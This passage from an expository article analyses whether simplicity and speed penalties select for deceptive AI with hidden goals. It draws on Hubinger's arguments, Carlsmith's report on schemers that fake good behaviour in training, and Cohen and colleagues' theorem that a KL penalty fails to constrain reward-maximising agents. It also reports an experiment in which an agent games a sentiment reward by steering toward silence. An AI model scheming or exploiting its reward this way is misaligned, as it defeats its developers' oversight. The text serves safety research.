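The second step rests on the idea that a search can finish sooner by accepting a short, slow program than by looking for the fastest one. Suppose a 20-bit program solves a problem in a million steps and a 40-bit program solves it in 1,000. Levin search reaches the 20-bit program after about 10^12 steps and the 40-bit program after about 10^15. To minimize total time, the search should stop at the shorter program. A penalty on the outer circuit's size thus leads its inner search to prefer simple programs.

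The construction is valid, but it shows only that the conclusion follows from the two assumptions. One commenter noted that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. Another asked why the smallest circuit would search when it could store the solutions or use good heuristics. Hubinger replied that storing a solution for every task eventually takes more gates than a learning algorithm, and gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The second commenter accepted that a table of solutions would not work there, but still expected direct heuristics to beat a general search.

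The assumption that the search finds a deceptive program also needs support. Hubinger argues that many short programs are powerful optimisers, and that most possible goals, especially simple ones, differ from the designer's. But a brute-force search of 10^12 steps can only reach programs of up to about 40 bits, which is very little space to encode a deceptive program. The assumption is more plausible if the inner search resembles neural network training, which can find much longer programs.

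A later commenter on *Open question* found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing answer to the original question, and suggested a narrower one. Can the search for the smallest circuit itself produce hidden goals, or do they always come from some other search inside the circuit? If the outer search is safe, designers could try to make every inner search use the same method, for example by rewarding forecasts from a safe inner search more than forecasts from an unsafe one. The commenter thought it totally unclear whether this would work through several levels of search.

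Restricting the circuit's form might also help. If the output of each gate may go to only one other gate, the circuit is a tree, and separate tasks can't share intermediate results. Replacing an unnecessarily large part with a smaller one that does the same task would then shrink the whole circuit, so the smallest tree would consist of the smallest solutions to its parts. But a tree would have to recompute a result each time it uses that result, which would make most useful programs impractically large.

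### Does deception take too long?

A program whose goal is the task can do it directly. A program with a different goal must also work out that doing the task serves that goal for now, and check whether it is still in training. These extra steps take time, so a penalty on running time might favour the program without a hidden goal.

The size of this effect depends on the form of the penalty. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so scheming that makes a program take 10 percent longer adds only 0.14 bits. The scheming program still has the lower total if its goal is even one bit shorter to write down. Scheming that made the program ten times slower would add only 3.3 bits.

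A designer could instead penalise running time at a fixed rate, such as one bit per thousand steps. On a task of a million steps, the extra 10 percent of running time would then add 100 bits to the penalty. But a high penalty also favours lookup tables and other shortcuts that are fast in training and fail on new cases.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) gives an example with spheres bouncing around in a box. In training, the spheres collide only with their neighbours. A short program checks every pair for collisions, while a fast one checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres start to mix. With 100 spheres that have six neighbours each, the fast program checks 300 pairs instead of 4,950, about a sixteenth of the work, and performs just as well in training. More varied training would expose the difference.

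Hubinger also doubts that deception takes much extra time. A program with memory can work out once that it should cooperate, store this conclusion and look it up later. If the program does its own search, the fastest search may favour short programs, as in the argument about circuits.

A penalty on time alone doesn't define a probability distribution over programs, because infinitely many programs can have the same running time. The penalty must also include length, so the designer has to choose how to weigh bits of length against steps of running time. Penalizing circuit size fixes that weighting automatically, but Hubinger sees no particular reason why it should be the right one for excluding deception.

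The effect of the penalty also depends on whether it applies to the longest running time or the average. If hard inputs take a million steps and easy ones take a thousand, a program can use 999,000 extra steps on every easy input without increasing a penalty on the longest time, whereas a penalty on the average increases with every extra step. Neither version removes the problem of stored conclusions.

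Hubinger is sceptical that speed penalties alone can solve the problem, but thinks favouring faster programs probably improves safety. Doing so might also make the resulting systems less capable, which would discourage people from using them.

### Which way trained networks lean

These arguments matter for neural networks only to the extent that training favours short or fast programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) theoretically connects language models to the Solomonoff prior. But actual training can be far from that ideal. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues on odd and even numbers of ones, training from random weights produced descriptions about 3,000 times longer than necessary.

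Training an ordinary network also does little to favor fast computations. A standard transformer of a given size does about the same amount of work per token on a text of a given length, whatever algorithm its weights implement, so scheming adds no work if it fits into unused capacity. It could still reduce performance by taking up capacity that the task needs. When a model writes out its reasoning, a penalty for each token does favor shorter reasoning.

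Hubinger considers evidence from *double descent*, a pattern in which a network's error on new cases falls as the network grows, rises to a peak around the size that just fits the training data, and then falls again. The smallest network that fits the data would therefore be near the peak. This counts against using total size as a measure of speed, but less against using the number of layers. A commenter noted that double descent experiments mostly vary the width of the layers, which hardly changes how many steps must happen in sequence. These experiments also measure only accuracy, so they don't show which networks have hidden goals.

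In a 2023 report on *schemers*, AIs that fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Carlsmith complains that people who discuss simplicity often don't make clear what kind they mean, or in what sense training selects for it. Hubinger defines an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down.

A schemer may save few bits by having a simpler goal. If a network already represents a million possible goals, pointing to any one of them takes only about 20 bits, so a simpler goal would save at most that many, in a network that may take up billions. Under Kt complexity, though, saving 20 bits would make up for running a million times slower, so even this small saving could outweigh the time spent on scheming. If each thousand steps instead adds one bit, 20,000 extra steps would cancel the saving.

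Carlsmith finds some comfort in the extra reasoning that scheming requires, because it may lower schemers' performance in training, and suggests that developers could deliberately increase this pressure against scheming. Overall, Carlsmith still puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are capable of it.

### Short policies that an imitator cannot rule out

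A preference for short programs can cause trouble even if no program in the prior has aims of its own. Developers often train a base model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase some reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Ortega and Braun use for the cost of a decision. Developers hope it will keep the final model from doing things that the people it imitates would never do.

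*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping an agent close to a base model can fail to keep it close to the trusted people the model imitates, if the model is a Bayesian imitator with a Solomonoff-style prior. Suppose the people never take a certain action in some situation, but the imitator, being uncertain, gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes the action in that situation then diverges from the imitator by only about 10 bits, but from the people by an infinite amount.

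Their theorem considers an event E that has never happened before, such as a new combination of circumstances. Once E happens, there is a policy whose expected utility is as close as one likes to the best attainable by the imitator's own predictions. Over the rest of the agent's lifetime, this policy diverges from the imitator by at most about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

- K(U) is the complexity of the utility function. If utility is just the sum of the rewards, this is very small.
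- K(E) is the complexity of the new event.
- K(vξ) is the complexity of a single number, the required utility v times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The policy needs this number to carry out its search, and one can choose v to make the number simpler.
- d is a small constant for the code that searches through policies.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's mixture with a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to the high-reward policy. The twin is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. Since E has never happened, the two have made the same predictions, and past data has not changed their relative weight. After E, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy a share of at least about 2^(−Δ), and an agent can follow that policy from then on for a total penalty of about Δ bits.

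If Δ is 300 bits and the agent takes another million actions, Δ averages out to 0.0003 bits per action. Only a strict limit on the lifetime total would prevent the switch.

More training data barely helps, because seeing more human actions affects the bound only by making simple unprecedented events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest new event in their second month of life.

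The danger also depends on the reward differing from what the designers want, so that policies with nearly the highest reward are harmful, and on the agent being clever enough to find one. The theorem relies on a prior that ignores running time. The high-reward policy has a short description because it searches through all possible policies until one scores high enough. That search could take too long for any real computer. An imitator that penalised long running times could give this policy much less weight, although a faster policy with a similar effect might still be short.

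Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral, an open language model, as the base model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a chat and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model rated the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at either 10 or 20 nats.

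With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply was neutral and earned 0.5. The agent spent most of its budget on establishing this pattern, which then cost very little to continue. It also switched from double to single line spacing, to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence with only moderate success. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts in pairs:

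| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They conclude that Mixtral makes simple behaviour more likely than it is among people, and that reinforcement learning exploits this. When episodes were longer but the total budget was the same, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter episodes, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often.

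The experiment did not test whether policies with nearly the highest reward are short in general. Silence may well earn the highest reward here, but that is not why it is simple. The evidence is also limited to one base model and seven training runs, one of which was discarded because its agent had learned too little.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, which happens with high probability under the right settings, any limit on a policy's divergence from this imitator also limits its divergence from the person. The policy then cannot take an action that the person would never take.

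Requests for help become rare in the long run, but the agent may have to wait for an answer when it meets something new. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility.
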